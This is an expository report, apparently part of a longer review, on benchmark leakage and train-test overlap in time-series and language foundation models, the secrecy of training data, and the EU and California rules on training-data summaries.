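The Chronos team took its data directly from the original provider, while Aksu and colleagues resampled data from a repository that had kept only Alabama. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the connection and left the solar data out of their corpora as a precaution, although the TiRex team noted that it was hard to verify that the copies were identical. The Sundial team says it removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but does not list them, so a reader cannot tell whether it removed this one.

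Researchers disagree about whether the same data at another frequency counts as overlap. The TimesFM and TiRex papers treat different frequencies as practically independent, while Moirai-MoE and FlowState are built to use patterns shared between frequencies. Meyer and colleagues argue that training on one frequency and testing on another is indirect leakage. The argument is strongest when the training data is finer than the test data, because 24 hourly values determine the daily total, while a daily total reveals much less about the hourly values.

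### What retraining Moirai showed

The GIFT-Eval team tested the effect of leakage by training a new model with Moirai's architecture on a corpus that did not overlap with the benchmark. They compared it with the original Moirai, whose corpus included data from nine of the benchmark's datasets. The results below, as reproduced by Meyer and colleagues, are percentage-error scores for five-minute traffic readings from Seattle, where lower is better.

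| Model size | Forecast length | With overlap | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Short | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Small | Medium | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Small | Long | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Large | Short | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Large | Medium | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Large | Long | 0.46 | 0.81 |

With overlap, error was at most 7% lower for the small model but as much as 61% lower for the large one. Not every dataset followed this pattern. On taxi data, the large model with overlap did better on short and long forecasts but worse on medium ones.

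The two corpora in this comparison differed in more than the overlap, so some of the gap may have other causes. It is also unclear which data overlapped. Meyer and colleagues write that the original Moirai had seen the test data, while Yang and colleagues describe the overlap as the benchmark's training splits. If Yang and colleagues are right, the original model had learned patterns from earlier readings of the same road sensors but had not seen the values it had to forecast.

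Wen and colleagues' experiment with two training corpora has a similar problem. The model whose corpus overlapped 23 of the GIFT-Eval test cases was slightly more accurate on the whole benchmark. On the other 74 cases the gap narrowed, and it reversed slightly when Wen and colleagues scored the whole range of predicted outcomes, which suggests that the overlap had helped. But the same model also had a small, statistically significant advantage on TIME, where there was no overlap (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 2.5%). Its broader corpus therefore had a real benefit as well, and the experiment cannot separate that benefit from the effect of the overlap.

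### Correlated series

The clearest demonstration of indirect leakage uses transport data from Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), whose experiment Meyer and colleagues recount, trained a model on bus, road and train traffic and used it to forecast metro ridership, which they had kept out of training. The average error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. However, nearly all the training data was closely correlated with metro ridership, which is far from true of a large mixed corpus.

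Meyer and colleagues therefore diluted the related data by training a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. They used it to forecast the S&P 500 index of US shares during the crash of early 2020. The seven indices ended in December 2019 in one version of the training data and continued through 2020 in the other. Related data from the test period made up about 1,600 of 205,000 observations.

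Each version was trained ten times from different random starting points. Up to 1 May 2020, the overlap reduced the average error by about 12%, from 217 to 190, and it lowered the error in eight of the ten pairs of runs. After that date, the average errors without and with the overlap were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

An interval calculated from the ten pairs puts the reduction between about 2% and 23%, so its size is uncertain even for this one crash. The series were also very closely related, since one was the Dow Jones, an index of large US companies that are also in the S&P 500. The training data without overlap began in 2015 and so contained no comparable crash, which means some of the benefit may have come from learning what a crash looks like rather than when this one happened. A third version trained on the 2008 crash could test this.

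### An upper limit from rain gauges

In their rain gauge study, Yang and colleagues compared Chronos's forecasts for gauges in its training corpus with its forecasts for other gauges in the same national network. Their upper limit of about 5% is for direct leakage in a model that people use.

The team first checked that the data was in the training corpus. Each test window had 576 days, the full length of a Chronos training sequence. The team compared 300 windows with the released training files day by day, after converting between tenths of a millimetre and hundredths of an inch. All but one matched exactly, and the exception had a day missing from the training file. The evidence that data from the other gauges is absent from the corpus is weaker because it rests on the list of datasets.

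If training on a window had made it easier to forecast, Chronos should have done better on the gauges in its corpus. It did slightly worse at all four model sizes. Part of the reason was that those gauges recorded rainfall that was harder to forecast, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for a measure of difficulty that does not depend on any model. They then calculated the largest advantage that was still consistent with the data. For the version with 46 million parameters, the adjusted difference was 3.15 nats in the wrong direction, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. A negative number would mean an advantage for gauges in the corpus, so

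largest advantage = 6.46 / 134.65 ≈ 4.8%

where 134.65 nats is the average cross-entropy for the other gauges. An advantage of that size would mean that the model gave about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred. Across the four sizes the limit was between 4.8% and 5.2%, or up to 5.7% when the team allowed for storms that reach several gauges at once.

As a check, the team ran five checkpoints from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose published corpora do not list these gauges. These checkpoints also did worse on the group of gauges that was in the Chronos corpus. When the team used them as a control and left out the difficulty adjustment, the limit was 5.8%.

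The limit, near 5%, is lower than the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. A true advantage would have had to reach 11.5% for the test to detect it four times out of five. The limit is lower than that because the measured difference was in the direction opposite to the one leakage would produce.

Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy because one standard error measure would have shown no leakage even if there had been some. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero whichever model made it. On at least 97% of windows, the standard measure gave the smallest Chronos model exactly the same score as each larger one.

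### How many copies a model needs to see

To find out when leakage becomes visible, Yang and colleagues built a small training corpus of rainfall windows and inserted 180 windows into it, between one and 32 times each. Some were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and some appeared only as blends with another window. They then continued training six released checkpoints on this corpus for ten passes, so a window inserted once appeared ten times in training.

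Training on rainfall improves forecasts of all rainfall, so the team compared the planted windows with 400 unplanted ones. It counted leakage as detectable when at least four out of ten planted windows improved more than 95% of the unplanted ones did, or when the planted windows' average improvement was clearly larger than that of the unplanted ones. The table gives the smallest number of exposures that met either test.

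| Checkpoint | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 709M parameters | 8 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200M | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500M | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, 46M | 20 | None | None |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10 only |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

"None" means no detection at up to 320 exposures. Lag-Llama's result for blends is probably a fluke, because it did not recur at higher doses. Yang and colleagues observed doses below ten only for the larger Chronos and TimesFM 1.0, so the other thresholds might be lower than those in the table.

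Chronos had far less exposure during its original training. Yang and colleagues estimate from the published settings that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 unblended training sequences. The chance that one of the exact 576-day test windows appeared was about one in 551. This plausibly explains the small effect in the rain gauge study.

The thresholds probably don't apply directly to ordinary pre-training. Planted copies made up 19% of the small corpus and came last in training, both of which make memorisation easier. But the larger Chronos model needed fewer exposures than the smaller one, so a much larger model might need even fewer.

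### Why the estimates differ

A limit of about 5%, an average effect of 12% and a reduction of 61% do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. They also refer to different error measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

The rain gauge study measured the extra benefit of having trained on the test record itself. Both groups of gauges were exposed to indirect leakage, because the Chronos corpus includes nearby gauges and reconstructed weather for the same days. The median correlation between a gauge outside the corpus and its closest match among the five nearest gauges in it was 0.63. Any benefit from having seen the same storms elsewhere would therefore cancel out when the two groups are compared. The stock market experiment measured that kind of benefit, so its 12% is compatible with the 5% limit. The small transformer could also have made up to 20 passes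 over its data, while Chronos saw each day of rainfall in unblended form about once.

The results for Moirai are harder to reconcile, since its scores improved greatly with overlap in one study and it memorised nothing in the other. Model size may be part of the reason. In the GIFT-Eval study, the large model improved most, but Yang and colleagues could plant copies only in the small model's training data, because the large one did not train stably on their corpus. The subject of the data may also matter. Road traffic follows daily and weekly routines, so a sensor's earlier readings are a good guide to later ones, whereas rain in 2011 is a poor guide to rain in 2013.

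None of these studies gives readers a way to correct a published score for overlap. The effect depends on the model, the subject and the number of exposures, and a list of datasets provides only some of that information.

### Test sets in the training of language models

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models of several sizes on corpora containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They then measured the models' loss on the test text and their scores when writing out solutions.

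With one copy of the test in the training corpus, models reached a lower loss than unlimited growth on clean data would be expected to produce. Researchers often describe loss as the sum of a term that shrinks as models and training runs grow and a constant, called the irreducible error, that growth would not remove. The loss with one copy was below the irreducible error estimated for the clean corpus. With 316 copies, the estimated irreducible error fell from 3.594 to 0.035.

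Scores on the written solutions improved most sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more at any number of copies. A small effect on loss can therefore appear long before a large effect on the score that developers advertise. Later fine-tuning on worked examples raised the scores of models with few copies in their pre-training data but lowered the scores of models with many.

The effect of a single copy may be compatible with the rainfall experiment, in which Yang and colleagues detected no effect in the two checkpoints they tested after one exposure. Each test had only ten planted windows. One stood out for Chronos and none for TimesFM, and the 95% intervals for the true shares reach 45% and 31%. An effect too small to detect in ten windows could still be visible in the average over a whole benchmark.

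Before developers trained on web-scale data, the designer of a language benchmark usually specified the training set as well. Now model developers choose the training data and often keep it private, so benchmark designers rarely know what is in it. Benchmark designers also often publish their test questions, which can then end up in the next web crawl. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried.

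Zhang, Klyman and colleagues propose that any developer who publishes results on a public test should also publish either the training data or statistics on how much of the test appears in it. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. Of 30 leading models with results published before September 2024, nine met this standard. Four of these, including StarCoder 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, had open training data. The developers of the other five, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, had published an analysis of overlap or filtered the tests out of the training data. The researchers contacted the remaining developers and obtained new information about three more models.

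Outsiders can look for overlap in some ways without the training data. They can give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in another. Benchmark designers can also insert a unique string of characters, called a canary, so that developers can filter out any page that contains it. But a developer can train a model not to reveal memorised text, and a question may be copied to another website without its canary. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues therefore regard these methods as checks on what developers report rather than as substitutes for it.

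Their proposal lets developers choose how to measure overlap. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but the percentages they publish might not be comparable. A developer who counts only word-for-word copies of a question would report less overlap than one who also counts questions with a few words changed, even if both had trained on the same data.

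## Training data that developers do not disclose

Most of the checks described so far depend on information that only the developer has, such as the names of the training datasets and the dates they cover. Since 2023, university researchers have measured how much such information companies publish. The latest round, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about the company's main model, such as whether the company states the size of its training data, and each yes earns one point.

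Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several others stricter. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5 points.

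Among the nine companies in both editions, the average score fell by only five or six points, and stricter indicators may explain part of the drop. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95, the highest so far.

Some information was lost regardless of how the researchers set the indicators. AI21 Labs reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024, but in 2025 it did not report the size of its newer model's corpus. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

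Five of the indicators concern the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects or sources, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, the lowest result for any topic in the index. Eight of the 13 met none: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other five stated the size of their data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met no other indicator in this group, while IBM met all five.

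### Developers state size most often

The same pattern appears in a newer audit of individual models, *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026). Islam and Zaman applied the 24 indicators that bear on pre-training to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. Developers had released the weights of all 41. For the 14 that Islam and Zaman class as open source, developers had also released training code and either the data or instructions for obtaining it.

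| Information about the data | Open weights only (27) | Open source (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Processing methods | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the corpus | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Mix of subjects or sources | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Access for a named outsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
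| Overlap with test data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows of zeros partly reflect strict criteria. The access criterion requires a developer to name a financially independent party that can inspect the data, so a corpus that anyone can download may still fail. The overlap criterion requires a figure for every test the developer reports. Meta checked Llama 3.1 against its main test sets but not every test it reported, and received no credit. Under the looser standard that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues used in 2024, nine of 30 models passed.

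Only five of the 37 entries that met the size criterion also met at least one of the criteria for languages and subjects. Eight of the 27 open-weight entries, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, met only the size criterion out of the 15 on data acquisition, processing and properties.

Size is probably the easiest fact to publish because it makes a model look impressive and gives rivals and copyright holders little they can use. For the same reason, it is of little use to readers who want to know what the model learned from. LOTSA's total of 27.6 billion time steps, for example, does not show that more than half of them come from simulated buildings. The size criterion is also lenient. Developers can round to one significant figure, so "1 trillion tokens" could mean anything from 950 billion to 1.5 trillion, and the criterion does not specify whether repeated text counts once or every time.

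Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within the same family. The later release met fewer criteria in 11 pairs, more in six and the same number in seven. Meta's Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 all met the size criterion, but Meta's description of their sources became less detailed after Llama 1. For Llama 1, Meta listed seven sources with their shares, from 67% for the web archive Common Crawl down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares for four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge, but not for named sources.

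The total can also stay the same when a developer stops meeting some criteria. The second and third generations of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, both met 17 criteria, but the third met three that the second had not and no longer met three others. One of those three was the amount of computation used in the final training run.

These results do not show that developers withdrew documents or hid anything on purpose. Islam and Zaman credited a release with earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, and some of the pairs are side branches of a family rather than successive generations. ChatGPT did the first round of coding. Both researchers checked it, but the second worked from records that the first had already reviewed, so some errors may remain. The sample leaves out models without public weights, such as GPT and Claude, and favours models with a technical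 report, so disclosure across the industry is probably worse than in the table.

### Degrees of non-disclosure

A model whose corpus is "not public" may come with a good deal of information about its data or almost none. The original Mistral 7B met none of the 15 data criteria in Islam and Zaman's audit. For TimeGPT-1, the MOMENT table lists little more than a total, so a reader cannot even tell whether the corpus suits a particular field.

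Some developers describe their data sources but not the amounts. AI21 Labs met 11 of the 12 indicators on data acquisition, several of which require developers to name the five largest sources of a given kind, but it met none of the five indicators on data properties. A list of sources without amounts can be more useful than a total without sources, because a reader can check whether the list includes the test data.

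Other corpora combine public datasets with private data that the developer describes only in general terms. Moirai 2.0's corpus, for example, includes Salesforce monitoring records that nobody outside the company can search. These records make up about 0.5% of the observations, so outsiders could recreate most of the corpus without them.

Private data matters much more for Toto, since Datadog's monitoring records supply 43% of its training mixture. According to *This Time is Different*, these records come from the company's internal systems, exclude customer data and carry no identifying labels. The team chose them based on which measurements Datadog's engineers used in dashboards, alerts and notebooks. BOOM's test data comes from a staging environment, where engineers try out software, while the training data comes from systems in live use. The Datadog team is certain that this separation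 prevents leakage. It should keep the same series from appearing in both sets, but outsiders cannot check whether related events, such as a fault in shared software, affected both environments at the same time.

Unreleased synthetic data differs from other unreleased data because a good description can partly replace the files. Ansari and colleagues released both the synthetic series for Chronos and the procedure used to generate them. Google has not released the synthetic series for the original TimesFM. Outsiders can generate similar data from a written description, but they need the program, its settings and its random seed to reproduce the data exactly.

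### Toto's private share: 43% or 75%

Published figures for the private share of Toto's training data differ. The 2026 review *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* describes a corpus of more than two trillion points, of which about 75% are Datadog's own. The 2025 paper on Toto, which the review cites, gives 43%.

The higher figure, 75%, does not fit the 2025 corpus. The corpus would have to contain 1.77 trillion private points, but only 1.59 trillion of its points are neither repeated nor synthetic, and these include the public datasets. Datadog's records could make up that share only if many of them were repeats.

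The review probably took its percentage from an earlier version of Toto, since it lists 103 million parameters and the 2025 paper lists 151 million. For the model in the 2025 paper, the correct figure is 43%, but the share depends on what the total includes. If the 43% refers to data points and none of the private ones are repeats, they number about 1.01 trillion, which would be 64% of the recorded, non-repeated data.

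### Why developers keep data secret

Anthropic cites competition and intellectual property as its reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators in the index. The argument has some force. Wen and colleagues gained more from a richer mix of data than from a larger model, so a developer that publishes its mix may save rivals expensive trial and error. IBM estimates that data processing accounted for $4 million of the $10 million it spent on its Granite 3 8B model.

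However, the index requires much less than a full recipe. A rival could do little with a corpus size rounded to one significant figure, and DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their corpus sizes while competing with the leading American companies. Some companies benefit from openness. IBM advertises Granite to businesses as a model they can trust, and the three highest scorers in the index all sell mainly to businesses. None of the three makes the most capable models, though, so this does not show that a market leader could publish its data mix without harming its business.

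Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Several are fighting lawsuits over it, and Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that names its sources may give claimants evidence and face legal costs that a secretive competitor avoids, even if the courts eventually decide that both acted lawfully. But secrecy also leaves authors unable to find out whether a company used their work. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. Copyright is hardly a reason to withhold a corpus's size or mix of languages, since neither identifies anyone's work.

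Privacy is a good reason not to release some raw data. A hospital's records can identify patients even without their names, and chat logs may contain anything a user typed. But developers can describe such data without releasing it, as Datadog did, or let selected outsiders inspect it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only company in the index that gives outside parties, such as auditors, access to its training data. Withholding the data also doesn't fully protect privacy, because a model can reproduce personal information from its training data.

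Contracts with publishers and other suppliers may forbid a developer to name them or disclose what it paid. Wan and colleagues therefore generally gave credit to companies that said a contract prevented disclosure. Yet IBM was the only company to name its licensed sources, despite many news reports of licensing deals. Some of the others may have had no licensed data to report. But contracts are unlikely to explain most of the silence, because a company prevented only by a contract from naming its sources could have said so and received the point.

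Google says that attackers who know where a developer collects data can plant harmful material there, which is known as data poisoning. The risk is most plausible for small, editable sources that a developer collects from repeatedly. It is less plausible for large public sources that attackers would guess anyway. Naming sources after training cannot help anyone poison the finished model, although it might help them poison the next one. Google also worries that outsiders could work out how it builds its models by combining figures on computation, model size and data.

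Apart from competition, these are reasons to withhold the names of sources or the raw files, but they do little to justify withholding the total size of the data, the shares of broad subjects or the date of the latest data.

### What outsiders can infer from computation

The amount of data used in training can be estimated from the amount of computation, which is the kind of inference that worries Google. For a standard transformer,

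C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens drawn. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing the number of operations by six times the number of parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens, the same as Meta's own figure. This match is a weaker test of the formula than it seems, because Meta may have used the same formula to calculate the number of operations. Islam and Zaman note that Meta does not explain how it measured the computation.

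Few developers make the calculation this easy. Only two of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for computation. Outsiders can instead estimate computation from the hours that chips ran, but this adds uncertainty. Meta reports 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 4. Each chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but training uses only part of that capacity. The total would be 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations if training used 30% of the capacity and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if it used 50%.

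Many companies also keep the number of parameters secret. If the estimates of computation and model size are each wrong by a factor of two, the estimate of data calculated from them could be wrong by a factor of four. Even a perfect estimate would count repeated text each time it was used, so it would measure the amount of data processed during training, not the size or content of the corpus.

### Membership tests and searches of model output

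A membership test looks for particular texts or series in the training data by checking whether the model predicts them better than comparable ones it cannot have been trained on. Like measuring effective cutoffs, this normally requires the model's probabilities. It also requires a fair comparison group, which can be hard to find, as Yang and colleagues discovered with rainfall from different periods.

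A negative result is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, since the same team exposed one model to exact copies hundreds of times and detected no effect. Tests on whole datasets are more promising, because many small effects can add up. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues detected a single copy of a benchmark this way, but they had trained the models themselves and could compare them with versions trained without the benchmark. Outsiders rarely have such a version of a commercial model.

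Researchers can also search a model's output for training data. Islam and Zaman cite work in which researchers recovered training examples this way, including some with personal information. If a model with no internet access reproduces a long passage from an obscure document that nobody put in the prompt, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Researchers cannot tell from the match which copy the developer used or how much similar text the corpus contains. A failed search is weak evidence that a text was absent, since a model does not memorise everything in its training data.

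This method is harder to apply to forecasting models. Two models can produce the same smooth daily cycle without having seen the same series. A forecast that matched random noise to several digits would be much stronger evidence, but many models average over possible outcomes, which smooths out the noise.

Website owners can also look for evidence in their server logs, which may show visits from a company's crawler, the program it uses to collect pages. A visit shows that the company fetched a page, but not that it kept the page after filtering and included it in the corpus. To recognize these visits, the owner needs to know the crawler's name, and only OLMo 3 met Islam and Zaman's criterion for naming the crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

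Of these methods, finding an exact match in a model's output is the most reliable way to show that something was in a corpus. None of them can reliably show that something was absent, which a claim of zero-shot performance requires.

### How to treat an empty cell

People who compile comparison tables should check whether a blank reflects secrecy or an incomplete search. The MOMENT table has a question mark for TimesFM's number of series, which was avoidable because Das and colleagues published the counts for each dataset. The correct entry would have been by far the largest in the row. The ten-point rise after companies responded to Wan and colleagues suggests that asking the developer can also help.

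If the information is still missing, the cell should say "not disclosed". "N/A" should be kept for questions that do not apply, such as the number of real series in a purely synthetic corpus. Whoever compiles the table should not fill the gap with the average of the other models. Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computation, so undisclosed corpora may well be larger than disclosed ones.

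A range is better than a blank when there is evidence for both ends. Liu and colleagues do not list the number of observations that Moirai 2.0 took from the training portion of GIFT-Eval. The whole benchmark has 177 million values, less than 0.1% of the corpus, so the missing number must be between zero and 177 million, which is precise enough for any comparison of size. An estimate based on computation may span a factor of ten or more, and the table should label it as an outside estimate of data drawn. If the models rank in the same order at both ends of the range, the missing number does not affect the conclusion.

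Whether to exclude a model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A study of how corpus size affects accuracy has to leave out models whose corpus size is unknown, and should list them, because the remaining models will mostly be the more open ones. A zero-shot ranking on public datasets should leave out models with undisclosed corpora or show them separately, but a live benchmark can include them.

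How to treat a partly disclosed corpus can depend on the test. Toto's private data consists of measurements from computer systems, so it is unlikely to contain hospital admissions, and a test on hospital admissions needs only a check of the public datasets. In a test on computer monitoring data, the private records could matter a great deal, so Toto's result should carry a warning that nobody outside Datadog can check them for overlap.

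## What laws and documentation standards require

Since 2 August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. California law has required one from developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026.

| What developers must disclose | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each kind of data | Number of data points, which can be a range |
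| Composition | Large public datasets, most-scraped websites, general descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets, types of data |
| Dates | Latest collection date, start and end of web crawling | Collection period, date of first use |
| Overlap with test data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public access to the data | None | None |

Neither law requires a developer to state how much of the data came from each source, so a reader could not work out how much of a corpus like LOTSA came from simulated buildings.

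### The European Union's size bands

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must fill in. The rule applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, and to all stages of training. Anyone who modifies an existing model reports only the data used for the modification. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish.

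For each kind of data, the developer ticks one of three boxes.

| Kind of data | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

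The template specifies which data to count more clearly than most comparison tables do. The figure covers the data "after pre-processing and before the training", so repeated passes don't count. The hypothetical developer who collected 12 trillion tokens, held 9 trillion after pre-processing and trained on 11.5 trillion, including repeats, would therefore tick the middle box for text, although the other two figures belong in the top one.

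The bands are so wide that much of that benefit is lost. The upper limit of the middle text band is 10,000 times the lower limit, so two models in that band could differ almost 10,000-fold in the amount of text they were trained on.

A developer that trains a model on 200 billion tokens of court records and one that trains a model on 9 trillion tokens of web text would both tick the middle box. The smaller corpus could grow to 40 times its size and stay in that box, while adding 12% to the larger one would move it to the top box. The top box has no upper limit, so it would include both the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and any larger corpus since.

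To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose what it calls "very broad ranges" for size and does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. In an optional comment, developers may give a more precise size or explain how they divided text into tokens.

### Sources and dates in the European summary

How much a developer has to reveal about a source depends on how it obtained the data:

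- **Public datasets.** The developer must name and link to every large one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind used in training.
- **Scraped websites.** The developer must name its crawler, give the months in which it collected pages, and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
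- **Licensed data.** The developer only has to report whether it has licensing agreements and which kinds of data they cover.
- **Other private data from third parties.** The developer must name the main datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

The developer must also give the latest month in which it collected any training data. The data itself may be older, as when a river-flow series downloaded in May 2026 ends in 2023. It cannot be newer, so anyone testing the model can safely use measurements taken after the stated month. The exception is a model that its developer keeps training. The developer must then update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially, so the published date can be months behind the model.

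### How the template would treat a forecasting corpus

The EU rule almost certainly does not cover the forecasting models in the MOMENT table. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. By the formula used earlier for language models, the longest training run described for the original TimesFM would have taken about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold. TimesFM also produces only numbers.

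The template is still worth testing on such a corpus because later developers may copy it. Developers would enter time series in a row labeled "Other", which requires an approximate size and the unit of measurement. This is more useful than the text bands, which, if applied to values, would put MOMENT's 1.23 billion and Toto's 2.36 trillion in the same box despite a 1,900-fold difference. However, the row does not require both a time-step count and a value count, so LOTSA could still be listed with either of its two published sizes.

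The template's section on synthetic data would miss most of the generated time series in this field, because it covers only data that developers made from the output of another AI model. KernelSynth's curves and TSMixup's blends would not count, since neither method uses an AI model. Data from simulated buildings would not count either, and LOTSA's developers could list it as an ordinary public dataset. They might not have to name it at all, because the template treats a pre-packaged collection as one dataset, so "LOTSA" with a link could be enough. This is tolerable for an open archive, because readers can follow the link and inspect the data.

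### Enforcement since August 2026

The rule was not enforced in its first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries and one similar document. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

The EU's AI Office gained its powers over foundation models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, examine models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but not these powers.

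Many summaries appeared shortly before that date. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family dates from 2 July, and its summary for Gemma 4 from 31 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) dates from 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) from 30 July. The law requires a summary by the time a model goes on the market. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, so the summaries for these two models were more than seven months late.

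Blankvoort and Pandit's group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, counted the public summaries again when the enforcement powers took effect. Its post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, also reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template requires this. There is no central register, so anyone comparing the summaries has to find them first, but one independent project, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, collects them in a single dataset and converts the size bands to numbers.

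The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Regulators also have more urgent matters to deal with than training summaries. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has also said that the AI Office will check whether developers filled in the form properly, but not whether they used particular works.

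### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents from January on 242 points, weighted by importance, and combined the results into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A data sheet for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Its only answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was a sentence about complying with privacy law. Microsoft had not labelled the document as an EU summary, so the company may not have intended it as one.

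These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for an image model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The weights also reflect the researchers' judgement of what matters.

Larger developers have generally done worse than Apertus. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of grades, gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both measures and Midjourney's models a D and a D+. Gemma 4 got a C on both. The lab's *Gemma 4* attributes those grades mainly to general answers where the template requires detail.

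### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a completed form can give only minimum sizes for the training data. OpenAI ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video, which means the corpus has more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

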